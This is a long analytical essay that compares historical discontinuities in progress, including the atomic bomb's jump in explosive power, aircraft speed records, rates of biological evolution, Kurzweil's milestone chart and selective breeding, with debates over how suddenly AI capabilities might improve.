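AI Impacts measures a jump by asking how long the same gain would have taken at the earlier pace. In an example from its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the earlier pace but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the earlier trend was exponential, the calculation uses doublings instead of units. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least 100 years "large", and "robust" if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend.

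Using this method, AI Impacts found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced these 14, because one event can affect several measures. The ten include the first transatlantic telegraph and the first intercontinental missile.

Measuring a jump in years of progress can mislead, because the result depends as much on how slow progress was before as on the size of the jump. The Eiffel Tower was a jump of about 10,000 years and the atomic bomb one of about 7,000, although the tower was less than twice as tall as the previous record holder. People had built almost nothing taller than the Egyptian pyramids for four thousand years, so even a modest gain in height equals millennia of progress at the earlier rate.

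How far ahead of its time a technology appears can depend just as much on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. That put it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing along a curve closer to a hyperbola, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

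### The trouble with looking for striking cases

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It gathered about 90 suggestions by asking people online and searching for steep graphs, and it offered $50 to $500 for strong historical examples, as Discover magazine reported. About a third of the trends it studied had a large, robust jump, but this doesn't mean that AI has a one-in-three chance of one. The search shows that large jumps happen but is weak evidence of how often, and AI Impacts itself treats its figures as a loose upper bound.

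Jumps were also more common in measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship. Sixteen of these measures had 73 of the 88 jumps, while six measures that came closer to a product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, had only 2. One reason may be that a rich customer can order a bigger ship or a taller tower even if it isn't much use. If the pattern holds for AI, a score on one narrow skill is more likely to jump than AI's general usefulness. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. It found none for AlexNet in image recognition either, though it had only two years of earlier data.

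Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. AI Impacts reported in 2020 that the growth rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which a material could carry electricity without resistance rose by 0.41 degrees a year until it jumped with a new material in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. AI Impacts describes the link as a quick observation that needs checking. Part of it may come from the method, since the first record on a much steeper trend will look like a jump if records are years apart. If the link is real, a jump in AI, which the first Mythos model may have been, would make faster progress afterwards more likely.

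### Explosives before and after 1945

Chemists compare explosives by how many kilograms of TNT match one kilogram of the explosive. Over about a thousand years, from early gunpowder to the 1940s, the best value rose from around 0.5 to 2, or by 0.14% a year. Fat Man, the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in August 1945, had a value of about 4,500. Grace (2015) of AI Impacts calculates that explosive power had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years before it doubled more than eleven times at once. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of earlier progress, or at least 3,000 under other assumptions about the earlier trend.

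The first atomic bombs used only a small fraction of their nuclear fuel. Wellerstein (2013) calculates in *Kilotons per kilogram* that only about 1.3% of the 64 kg of uranium in Little Boy, the Hiroshima bomb, reacted. The 4.4-ton bomb still released as much energy as 15,000 tons (15 kilotons) of TNT. Fat Man used about 15% of its plutonium, but it needed 2.4 tons of ordinary explosives to compress the plutonium, so it released only slightly more energy per kilogram of bomb than Little Boy.

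Even wasteful nuclear bombs were far more powerful than TNT because they used a different source of energy. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, while fission releases it by splitting nuclei, where the forces are much stronger. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) lists 4.6 megajoules per kilogram for TNT and about 80 million for uranium. The most energy-dense chemical fuel on the list has 142 and the least energy-dense nuclear source has more than 580,000, with nothing in between.

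Grace argues that nobody could have started with a weak atomic bomb and improved it gradually. In a chain reaction, each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split other nuclei. If the lump of material is too small, too many neutrons escape and there is no nuclear explosion. The writer Gwern objected in a comment that weak atomic bombs are possible. Poor-quality plutonium makes a bomb blow itself apart early, and the United States later built a weapon with the power of only 10 tons of TNT. But a weak bomb can still be powerful for its weight. According to figures that Wellerstein quotes from the weapon designer Theodore Taylor, even the least efficient fission warheads released about 500 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. If the first bomb had been that inefficient, the jump would still have been eight doublings, or roughly 5,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

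No AI index has jumped the way explosives did with the atomic bomb, when energy per kilogram grew more than 2,000-fold from one explosive to the next. METR's time horizon grew 180-fold over the three years from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. A smooth trend in AI so far therefore does not rule out a jump, but the atomic bomb's jump had a specific physical cause, and it is unclear what could cause a similar one in AI.

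### Did the Manhattan Project make the jump less sudden?

Some people think the atomic bomb looks sudden only because the work was secret and nobody counts unfinished weapons. Around 1939, most physicists came to believe such a bomb was possible. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build it, then took three years (Park, 2023, *How Have Nuclear Weapons Evolved Since Oppenheimer and the Trinity Test?*). It cost between $20 billion and $26 billion in 2014 dollars, about 90% of which went on factories and nuclear material. Progress inside the project was gradual, as the factories slowly accumulated uranium and plutonium. Because material was so scarce, the scientists solved many practical problems before their first test, which made the first bomb much better than first versions usually are. With plenty of material, they might first have tested a crude device too heavy to drop from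 a plane.

But six years is very short for a jump this large. Spread evenly from 1939 to 1945, the improvement amounts to explosive power per kilogram growing 3.6-fold a year, after a thousand years of growth at 0.14% a year. Actual progress wasn't this even, since no army in 1942 had an explosive a hundred times as powerful as TNT. Grace adds that the spending doesn't explain the size of the jump, because if countries had spent a little on nuclear weapons every year for centuries, they would still have had none for a long time and then very powerful ones.

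The long preparation therefore made the jump more predictable, but not much smaller. A physicist who knew how much energy fission releases and saw the factories going up could have expected a huge improvement, but someone with only a chart of earlier explosives could not. AI forecasters who extend a line through the test scores of released models are closer to the person with the chart, especially when companies keep their newest models and methods secret.

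### More energy, more destruction or a lower cost

Bombs kept getting more powerful after 1945. On 30 October 1961, the Soviet Union tested the most powerful one ever made (Wellerstein, 2021, *An unearthly spectacle*). It released about 50 megatons of energy, over 3,000 times as much as Little Boy. The table compares the two bombs on three measures.

| Measure | Little Boy, 1945 | Soviet bomb, 1961 | Yearly factor |
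|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, in tons of TNT | 15,000 | 50 million | 1.65 |
| Energy per kilogram of bomb, in tons of TNT | 3.4 | 1,850 | 1.47 |
| Area destroyed, relative to Little Boy | 1 | about 220 | 1.40 |

Total energy doubled about every 17 months, roughly as fast as computing became cheaper in the decade after the war. Much of the gain came from fusion, which joins light nuclei and releases nearly three times as much energy per kilogram of fuel as fission. A fission bomb sets off the fusion fuel, and designers can add more fuel to get a bigger explosion. Yields grew about 2.5-fold a year until the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test, which reached about 10 megatons in 1952, but only about 1.2-fold a year afterwards.

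The area destroyed grew more slowly than the energy because a blast spreads in three dimensions, while a city is spread over only two. The radius of destruction grows roughly with the cube root of the energy Y, so the area grows with Y^(2/3), and eight times the energy destroys only four times the area. For this reason, Our World in Data's *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2026) uses "equivalent megatons", which give small warheads more weight.

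Explosives show no jump in 1945 when measured by cost. AI Impacts estimates that an additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars. TNT had cost about $10,500 per ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate, another common explosive, about $5,600 for the same energy. Including the cost of the Manhattan Project, spread over the nine bombs built by 1946, raises the atomic figure to $111,000 per ton. All of these numbers are rough, because the atomic bomb price comes from an anecdote about an admiral and a pilot, and the prices of ordinary explosives leave out the rest of the bomb.

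The atomic bomb compares even less favorably when measured by area destroyed. By the Y^(2/3) rule, a 20-kiloton bomb destroys about as much area as 740 one-ton bombs. The TNT for those would have cost less than $8 million, compared with about $335 million for the atomic bomb, but this excludes the cost of delivery. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, points out that planes and crews seem to have cost far more than the bombs they carried, and an atomic attack needed only one bomber. Allied aircraft dropped 160,800 tons of bombs on Japan's home islands during the war, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946). The two atomic bombs released as much energy as 36,000 tons of TNT. The cost of destruction may therefore have fallen suddenly once delivery is included, but AI Impacts didn't try to measure this.

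Grace considers a reason why cost might improve more smoothly than performance. If projects become slightly cheaper every year, people will start each one when it is barely worth doing, so none will suddenly become a bargain. She thinks the atomic bomb is poor evidence for this theory, because nobody had considered building one earlier and rejected it as too expensive. The bomb's cost then fell slowly. An American plan from 2013 implies about $400 per ton, an improvement by a factor of only 1.06 per year since 1946, though some of the plan's 3,000 weapons may have been refurbished old ones.

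Bombs stopped growing after 1961, although engineers could have made bigger ones. American officials believed they could build a 100-megaton bomb half as heavy as the Soviet one, Wellerstein writes, but concluded that its weight and width would make it very undesirable. More accurate missiles could destroy a target with less energy, and several light warheads fit on one missile. The American W-76 warhead releases 100 kilotons and weighs 164 kg. About 165 of them weigh as much as the Soviet bomb, and by the Y^(2/3) rule they would destroy 2.6 times the area with a third of the energy. The W-76 releases less energy than the Soviet bomb, both in total and per kilogram, but is much more useful to an army, so a chart of either measure would show military technology getting worse when it was improving.

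### Aircraft speed from 1906 to 1976

The official aircraft speed record has a much more regular history. It covers crewed aircraft that take off under their own power, which excludes rocket planes launched from larger aircraft. The Wright brothers first flew in 1903, but the first official record dates from 1906.

| Period | Record at the end (mph) | Average gain per year (mph) | Yearly factor |
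|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 to 1913 | 127 | 15 | 1.26 |
| 1913 to 1934 | 441 | 15 | 1.06 |
| 1934 to 1955 | 822 | 18 | 1.03 |
| 1955 to 1965 | 2,070 | 129 | 1.10 |
| 1965 to 1976 | 2,193 | 11 | 1.005 |
| Since 1976 | 2,193 | 0 | 1 |

Aircraft speed grew by the largest yearly factor in the first seven years, when aircraft were slow and any improvement was proportionally large. In miles per hour, it rose steadily for half a century and then about seven times as fast for a decade. The choice of vertical axis again affects when progress looks fastest, even though miles per hour is a good unit. On either scale, progress clearly accelerated in the decade after 1955 compared with the two decades before it, but even that decade's factor of 1.10 per year is slow compared with computing.

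The jet engine made this possible, but not at once. The tips of a propeller move faster than the aircraft, and propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound. A jet engine instead pushes the aircraft forward with a stream of hot exhaust. The last piston-engined record before the war was 469 mph in 1939, and the first official jet record was 606 mph in 1945. The record therefore rose by 21 mph a year, only a little faster than before. The rise looks smooth partly because the official records leave out secret wartime flights, including one in 1941 in which a German rocket plane reached 624 mph.

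In March 1956, the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, raised the airspeed record from 822 to 1,132 mph. The RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2* describes its triangular wing and its jet engine with an afterburner, which adds thrust by burning a lot of extra fuel in the exhaust. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* equates the jump to 19 years of progress at the earlier rate, and finds no other jump of more than ten years. That estimate assumes that speed normally rises by a constant number of miles per hour each year. If speed is instead assumed to have grown by a constant percentage each year since 1906, the aircraft was only about four years early. As with sequencing and disks, a new method led to a burst of progress, but the burst came a decade after the first jet record.

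The same steady progress produced a huge jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Until 1919, ships were the fastest way across, because no plane could fly that far without stopping. But planes were getting faster and flying farther each year, and the first to cross nonstop was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. AI Impacts counts that as 351 years of progress. AI could produce similar jumps even if its underlying abilities don't improve any faster than before. A model that can do 95% of a job may replace nobody, but a slightly better one that can do all of it could be far faster and cheaper than a person.

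### Why the speed record still stands

The record has not moved since July 1976, when the Lockheed SR-71, an American spy plane, reached 2,193 mph. Part of the reason is physical. At a given height, the power needed to overcome air resistance rises with roughly the cube of speed, so flying twice as fast takes about eight times the power. Heat is another serious problem. Air that comes to rest against the front of an aircraft reaches a temperature of about

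T₀ = T(1 + 0.2M²),

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air above absolute zero and M is the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. High in the atmosphere, the air is at about −56 °C, and the SR-71 flew at about 3.3 times the speed of sound, which gives more than 400 °C. Ordinary aluminium is too weak at such temperatures, so Lockheed built the plane mostly from titanium. At twice the speed, the formula gives about 1,800 °C, which would melt steel.

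These difficulties make faster flight expensive but not impossible. The rocket-powered X-15, which a bomber carried into the air, reached 4,519 mph in 1967, and an uncrewed NASA aircraft reached 6,755 mph in 2004. But no customer was willing to pay for a faster crewed aircraft that could take off by itself.

Armed forces had paid for most of the progress in aircraft speed, but missiles gave them a much faster way to deliver weapons. The Soviet Union successfully tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957. Early intercontinental missiles travelled at about 11,000 mph and cut the time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from around 14 hours to 24 minutes, according to AI Impacts. Britain cut its programmes for crewed combat aircraft the same year, and the Fairey Delta 2 never led to a fighter, according to MiGFlug's *The British Jet That Flew Faster Than the Sun*. Spy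 satellites later took over much of the SR-71's work. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound, but few would pay the fare, and the airlines retired it in 2003.

The speed record was therefore still rising quickly eleven years before it stopped for good. Aircraft kept improving after that, but airlines wanted planes that were cheaper to run, so manufacturers worked on that instead of speed. Something similar could happen in AI. The cost of running the record-setting model on a benchmark has been rising several-fold a year. If customers found that slightly weaker models did their work just as well, companies might stop paying for new records while cheap models continued to improve.

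This seems less likely for AI than it was for aircraft, at least in the near future. A more capable model can do jobs that no earlier model could, instead of just doing the same job sooner, as a faster plane does. AI companies also use their own models, so a better model that speeds up their research can be worth building even when few people outside the company would pay for the improvement.

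## Biological evolution

Biological evolution is by far the slowest process in this comparison, but people cite it as evidence both that progress keeps accelerating and that AI could improve suddenly. Human ancestors took millions of years to evolve large brains. People then went from farming to spaceflight in about ten thousand years, with nearly the same brains throughout.

### How biologists measure the pace

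Biologists have two main units for the speed of evolution, and De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, give formulas for both. The darwin measures proportional change per million years:

darwins = ln(z₂/z₁)/t,

where z₁ and z₂ are a trait's average values at the start and end, and t is the time between them in millions of years. A trait that evolves at one darwin grows by a factor of about 2.7 in a million years. The haldane measures change per generation, relative to how much individuals differ from each other:

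haldanes = (z₂ − z₁)/(s·g),

where s is the standard deviation of the trait within the population and g is the number of generations.

Three million years ago, the human-like apes called *Australopithecus* had brains of about 450 cubic centimetres, and people today have brains of about 1,350. This threefold increase gives a rate of ln(3)/3, or 0.37 darwins, and a doubling time of 1.9 million years. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses a fourfold increase over five million years, which gives 0.28 darwins and a doubling time of 2.5 million years. At either rate, brains grew by less than 0.00004% a year. If the standard deviation of brain size was about a tenth of the average and a generation lasted 25 years, the threefold increase amounts to roughly 10 standard deviations in 120,000 generations, or a little under 0.0001 haldanes.

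The growth in brain size seems to have ended. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do today, and Yudkowsky concludes that selection hasn't strongly favoured larger brains in very recent evolution. Large heads make childbirth difficult, and the brain already uses about 20% of the body's energy.

Generations are often a better unit than years for measuring evolution, because selection works by changing who reproduces. Clamons, in *Metaphors for Biology*, puts the split between human ancestors and those of the other great apes about 300,000 generations ago. The bacteria in Richard Lenski's long-running laboratory experiment have gone through 80,000 generations in 35 years. Their cells doubled in volume in roughly the first 1,800 generations, about 40 times as fast per generation as human brains grew. But between about generations 10,000 and 50,000, their volume grew only 1.4-fold,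 slightly slower per generation than the human brain. The bacteria probably had many easy improvements available when they entered a new environment, much as engineers did after the invention of parallel sequencing.

### Why recent evolution looks fast

In 1983 the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich showed that measured rates of evolution are higher over shorter intervals. According to *Three modes of evolution?* (2024), changes in fossils are as large over a hundred years as over a hundred thousand, so the measured rate is a thousand times lower over the longer interval.

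One reason measured rates of evolution are lower over longer periods is that evolution often reverses. Suppose a bird's beak grows 5% in a dry decade and shrinks again when the rain returns. During the dry decade it evolves at about 4,900 darwins, fast enough to double in size every 142 years. If the beak is only 5% larger after a million years of such swings, its rate over the whole period is 0.05 darwins.

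More generally, if the typical change over an interval t is proportional to t^b, the rate is proportional to t^(b − 1). When b = 0, long intervals bring no more change than short ones, so the rate over an interval ten times as long is a tenth as high. In a random walk, steps in opposite directions partly cancel out and b = ½, so a hundred times as much time brings ten times as much change, at a tenth of the rate. Changes in fossils look more like a random walk over very long periods. The rate is the same over all intervals only if change proceeds steadily in one direction (b = 1).

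De Lisle and Svensson argue that a falling rate is therefore almost inevitable and reveals little about evolution. They re-analysed six datasets, including more than 5,000 records of changes in vertebrate body size, and found that differences in interval length alone explained over 99% of the pattern. Simulations of evolution at a constant underlying pace also produced falling rates. They write that it is more straightforward to look at how much total change accumulates over time.

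Comparing rates of evolution measured over different lengths of time can make the present look exceptional when it isn't. Biologists can measure living animals a few years apart, but the fossils they compare are often many thousands of years apart. A chart that combines the two will show evolution speeding up towards the present even if its pace hasn't changed.

Technologies have a milder version of the same problem. A technology's best result to date can't get worse, so no reversals cancel out its gains, but bursts and stalls still average out over time. The cost of DNA sequencing fell 21-fold in its best year, but an average of only 1.8-fold per year from 2001 to 2022. Most estimates of AI's falling prices cover less than two years, so it is fairer to compare them with sequencing's best two years than with its two decades.

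### Kurzweil's chart of milestones

Kurzweil claims that evolution accelerated and technology continues the same trend. His best-known chart in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) plots milestones from the first cells to the computer, with the date of each on one axis and the time until the next on the other. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* describes this pattern as a hyperbola, which would make the milestones infinitely frequent at a finite date.

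The obvious objection is that people remember recent events better and value them more. Suppose someone lists one great event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so history seems to be speeding up. Someone in the year 1000 could have made the same kind of list and concluded that history was speeding up towards their own lifetime. Any list with about as many events from the past century as from the nine centuries before it will show this pattern, whatever the true pace of change.

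The data behind the chart don't rule this out. Modis, a physicist and forecaster, writes in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that all the data for the graphs in Kurzweil's first chapter came from two of Modis's own articles. He had collected lists of major events from sources such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Kurzweil claimed support from 15 independent sources, but one list had no dates until Modis added them, another consisted of Modis's own guesses, and a third was an average of the others.

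The original study, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002), combined 302 dates from 13 lists into 28 milestones. Only one of the 12 lists by other people covered the twentieth century, so most of these scientists had not filled their lists with events from their own lifetimes. Modis needed recent events and added his own list, so the steepest part of the curve depends heavily on his choices. The one outside list that covered the century was Carl Sagan's calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into a single year. Modis noticed that Sagan seemed to have looked for something to put in each of the last seconds, each of which covers more than 400 years.

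The method of combining the lists may also have helped produce the pattern. Modis sorted the dates into periods that get logarithmically longer further back in time, choosing the periods so that each contained one cluster of events. He says the clusters were already visible when he plotted the dates on ordinary scales. Still, looking for one milestone in each of these periods will tend to produce milestones evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, much like those in Kurzweil's chart.

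Modis wanted to measure complexity, so he defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, then

ΔC = I/ΔT,

where ΔC is the added complexity, I is the shared importance and ΔT is the time until the next milestone. This gives no independent measurement of complexity, because ΔC is just the gap turned upside down. If a historian removes a milestone halfway between two others, the complexity that the earlier one added falls by half, although nothing in history has changed.

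Modis reached the opposite conclusion to Kurzweil from these data. He fitted both an exponential and an S-shaped curve to them, and the S-shaped curve fitted slightly better. On that curve, change was fastest around 1990 and would then slow down. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that the data could equally be the first half of an S-shaped curve or the approach to a singularity. Modis later wrote that the fits were too uncertain to take seriously.

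The two curves made different predictions. The exponential one implied new milestones in about 2008, 2015 and 2018, and Modis's update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* reports that none appeared. That is a matter of opinion, since someone else might count the smartphone or deep learning. The exponential curve failed more clearly in 2025, for which it implied more milestones than in the entire twentieth century, as Modis (2012) calculated in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. It is hard to see how anyone could find that many, even in AI.

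But S-shaped curves are also unreliable when part of the curve is still in the future. In the same chapter, Modis expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% within ten years. By then, about two-thirds of the world's population was online.

Modis's latest version, *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), has the same weakness. It lists 14 milestones from fire to AI, which he dates to 2023, a decade before his earlier curve had predicted the next milestone. The last four gaps are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. He fits a bell-shaped curve that puts the next milestone around 2050 and later ones further apart, but his data don't show that slowdown yet, since the most recent gap is the shortest. The gaps also depend on how he groups events. He counts electricity, the telephone, radio, cars and aeroplanes as one milestone,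 and separating them would add several milestones around 1900. Modis calls the method approximate.

Charts like these also mix biological evolution with cultural change. In Modis's latest list, every milestone after the appearance of *Homo sapiens* and spoken language is cultural. History sped up greatly after that, mostly because people began to pass on inventions, so the speedup doesn't show that natural selection got faster.

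Some separate evidence suggests that human genes have been changing faster. Yudkowsky mentions a 2007 claim that the rate of genetic change rose a hundredfold after farming began, though he notes that much of the change may be in traits such as skin colour and the ability to digest milk. The claim also compares the last ten thousand years with a much longer period, so Gingerich's warning applies.

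### How much did a slightly different brain change?

People bring evolution into debates about AI mainly because humans overtook other apes so quickly. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes the usual argument: apes no more capable than chimpanzees evolved into a species with language, art and science in a geologically short time, so AI might make a similar leap after a modest change in its design or size.

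Yudkowsky argues that human evolution counts against the view that each step in intelligence always requires exponentially more computing power. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains and look much like scaled-up versions of them. Some of the difference in intelligence must come from better "algorithms" for processing information, but evolution had only a few hundred thousand generations to improve these. Large gains in intelligence therefore didn't need a hundredfold increase in brain size.

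He also argues that further increases in intelligence continued to be useful. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking were of little use, natural selection should favor the smaller brain that uses less energy. Brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

The improvements don't seem to have become much harder to find either. The step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took roughly 3.2 million years, and the step from there to modern humans took 1.8 million. Yudkowsky supports this with standard results from population genetics. If a mutation gives its carriers a reproductive advantage s, it spreads through the whole population with a probability of about 2s, and takes about

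2·ln(N)/s

generations to do so, where N is the size of the population. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, that is a 6% chance and 875 generations, or about 22,000 years for humans. Mutations with a tiny advantage nearly always disappear by chance. If each improvement to the brain had been worth far less than the one before, the brain would more or less have stopped evolving.

This is a good argument that smarter individuals continued to have more surviving children, but a much weaker guide to how quickly intelligence grew. If people compete for mates or status, being slightly cleverer than a rival can bring a large reward, even if it barely helps with solving problems. Yudkowsky accepts that this kind of competition would weaken his argument. He also thinks that selection on brains intensified during human evolution, so brain growth could have sped up without improvements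 getting any easier.

It is also hard to say how much of humanity's advantage over chimpanzees comes from better individual brains rather than from language and a larger population. Nobody could build a nuclear weapon alone, and chimpanzees are fewer in number and can't share knowledge through language. Yudkowsky makes this point himself.

AI progress so far doesn't show a comparable threshold. If training compute grows threefold a year, as Kwa estimates, it quadruples about every 15 months. It has quadrupled several times since GPT-3, and benchmark scores have improved steadily, without a leap like the one from apes to humans. Training compute isn't the same as brain size, and a threshold may still lie ahead, but a fourfold increase in compute isn't enough by itself to produce such a leap.

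### Evolution wasn't trying to build engineers

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to this argument in "Takeoff speeds" (2018). *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his claim that chimpanzee evolution "is not primarily selecting for making and using technology". Chimpanzees need to find food, avoid predators and deal with other chimpanzees, and the abilities that made humans successful help little with these tasks. Evolution could therefore have missed simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at science or engineering. Once such abilities began to help human ancestors reproduce, selection favoured them, and they improved quickly.

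AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful from the start, so Christiano expects usefulness to improve fairly continuously. He thinks people should find simple, powerful changes long before AI is as capable as a person. A comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* identifies this as the weak step in the argument. Such changes to chimpanzees probably existed, since humans evolved, so the argument depends on whether AI researchers would overlook similar ones.

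AI developers seem to have left a fairly simple idea, the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, unused for a while. They released the first such models only in 2024. Progress then sped up, but the initial jump equaled less than a year of progress at the old pace.

AI Impacts' study of historical trends also gives Christiano some support, since it found few jumps in measures close to a product's purpose. But the atomic bomb was a huge jump even though armies had wanted more powerful explosives for centuries. Working towards a goal doesn't guarantee gradual progress if the best solution depends on a mechanism nobody has discovered yet.

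How directly developers select for what they want is also debatable. They train models to predict text and then to solve tasks that a computer can mark. METR found that models remained much weaker at tasks requiring judgement. If good judgement is mostly a side effect of this training, it could improve suddenly, as engineering ability did in human ancestors. Christiano's argument becomes stronger if developers learn to measure judgement and train for it directly.

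### Culture as the faster process

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, agrees that there was a sudden jump but attributes it to culture. Animals pass on their genes, but nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Humans began to teach each other, so knowledge could build up over many lifetimes without any further change in the brain.

Pope roughly estimates how much this mattered. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. If only one in 10,000 of these becomes part of a culture's lasting knowledge, culture still gets more than 100,000 updates in the time that genetic evolution gets one.

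The figure of 100,000 is much less certain than the general point. Pope chose the one in 10,000 as a cautious guess, and he treats one moment of learning as equal to one generation of selection, although selection can act on many genes at once. If culture had always evolved 100,000 times as fast as genes, it would have matched three million years of genetic evolution in 30 years. Nothing like that happened for most of human history. In Modis's latest list, 200,000 years separate the first speech from the first burials. Cultural evolution probably sped up as populations grew and people invented better ways to store knowledge, such as writing.

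Genes and culture also influenced each other's evolution. Better toolmaking and cooking would have favored people who learned well, and their descendants could then improve the tools further. This makes it hard to separate the effects of culture from those of the brain, as both Yudkowsky's and Pope's arguments require.

Pope's main conclusion is that AI developers have no similar wasted learning to exploit. They spend most of their computing power on long training runs, and a model keeps what it learns during training. Developers usually train each new model from scratch, but this wastes little learning because each model uses much more computing power than the last. If every model used four times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only a third as much as the newest.

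This reply is more convincing about training than about what happens afterwards. An AI agent may spend days learning how a company's software works and then lose most of that knowledge when the job ends, as happens when an animal dies without teaching its young. Some of the knowledge can survive in notes the agent leaves, or in records of its work that developers use to train later models. A much better way to combine the experience of millions of copies could make AI improve faster, just as language did for humans. Yudkowsky similarly asks whether humans are only slightly past the threshold of sharing knowledge, since AI systems could copy whole skills from one to another. He adds that printing seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing had, so better ways of sharing knowledge can speed up progress more than once.

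### Where training resembles selection

Training and natural selection both improve a system through many small changes, without anyone designing the result in detail. Both also favour whatever improves a particular measure, such as a training score or reproductive success, which may not be the ability that people later care about. For example, chimpanzees did not evolve the ability to do engineering, and training on checkable tasks may produce poor judgement.

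Evolution depends on random mutations, and selection can take hundreds of generations to spread a useful one. If a second mutation helps only in combination with the first, selection favors it only weakly until the first is common, which slows the evolution of complicated organs. AI training, by contrast, usually calculates how to change each of a model's billions of internal numbers to reduce its errors, then adjusts them all together, many thousands of times in one run.

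Training also changes what a model knows, whereas genes mostly provide instructions for growing a brain that still has to learn. In this respect, training is closer to an animal's lifetime of learning than to the evolution of its species. AI research is more like evolution, because researchers choose a design, test it and keep the best ideas for the next model. But researchers can also plan several steps ahead, borrow ideas from a rival, and start again if a design turns out badly.

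Evolution is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI will improve. Its slowness doesn't suggest that AI must be slow, because training involves no wait for organisms to reproduce. The sudden success of humans doesn't show that AI will make a similar leap either, unless AI has a comparable bottleneck. Pope still thinks AI could improve very quickly if it took over AI research or learned to find its own training data. He expects either to cause a smaller jump than human culture did, because neither would suddenly replace the existing process with one many orders of magnitude faster.

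## Selective breeding of animals and crops

Selective breeding is evolution in which people choose the parents, and it can be much faster than natural selection. Early farmers changed their crops mostly without meaning to. Clamons estimates that the typical crop took about 1,400 generations to become recognisably domesticated, and barley took almost 10,000. In a Soviet experiment that began in 1952, researchers deliberately bred the friendliest silver foxes with each other. Foxes that actively sought human attention first appeared after six generations and made up half of the young after 30.

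Strong natural selection can be almost as quick. During the industrial revolution, soot blackened the trees around Manchester, and birds ate the light-coloured peppered moths that stood out against the bark. Within 47 generations, most of the moths there were dark.

### The equation for yearly gain

Breeders estimate how fast a trait will improve with the equation

ΔG = i·r·σ/L,

where ΔG is the average genetic gain per year. The numerator goes back to the geneticist Jay Lush, as Cobb, Juma and colleagues (2019) explain in *Enhancing the rate of genetic gain in public-sector plant breeding programs*, and Eberhart later added the division by time.

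- Selection intensity, i, is how far the chosen parents are above the average of their generation, in standard deviations. *Genomic selection and genetic gain for nut yield*, a study of macadamia trees, uses 2.338 for the best 2.5% and 2.665 for the best 1%.
- Accuracy, r, is the correlation between the breeders' estimates of genetic merit and the true values. It is 0 for blind guesses and 1 for perfect knowledge.
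- The genetic standard deviation, σ, is a measure of the genetic differences among the animals, as *Genetics of animal health and disease in cattle* puts it. If there were none, it wouldn't matter which animals became parents.
- The generation interval, L, is the average age of parents when the offspring that replace them are born.

Suppose the genetic standard deviation of a cow's yearly milk yield is 600 kg. If breeders use only the best 1% of animals as parents (a selection intensity of 2.665) and estimate their genetic merit with an accuracy of 0.7, each generation gains 2.665 × 0.7 × 600, or about 1,119 kg. With a generation interval of 5 years, that is 224 kg a year. If breeders cut the interval to 2.5 years and nothing else changes, the gain rises to 448 kg a year, so ten years of progress take five, a speed-up factor of 2.

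The other terms offer less room for improvement. Using the best 1% instead of the best 2.5% means rejecting 60% of those parents but raises the yearly gain by only 14%. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so a breeder who starts at 0.7 can improve it by at most 43%. Cobb and colleagues therefore consider shorter breeding cycles the most promising way for public crop breeders to speed up without much larger programmes. The few reliable estimates of yearly gain in programmes that serve small farmers in developing countries are well under 1%, and the pace doesn't seem to have risen in 30 years. A Brazilian programme that repeatedly crossed its best upland rice plants gained 3.6% a year over three cycles.

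If all four terms in the equation stay the same, a trait improves by the same amount every year, so its progress is linear rather than exponential.

### Maize, milk and chickens

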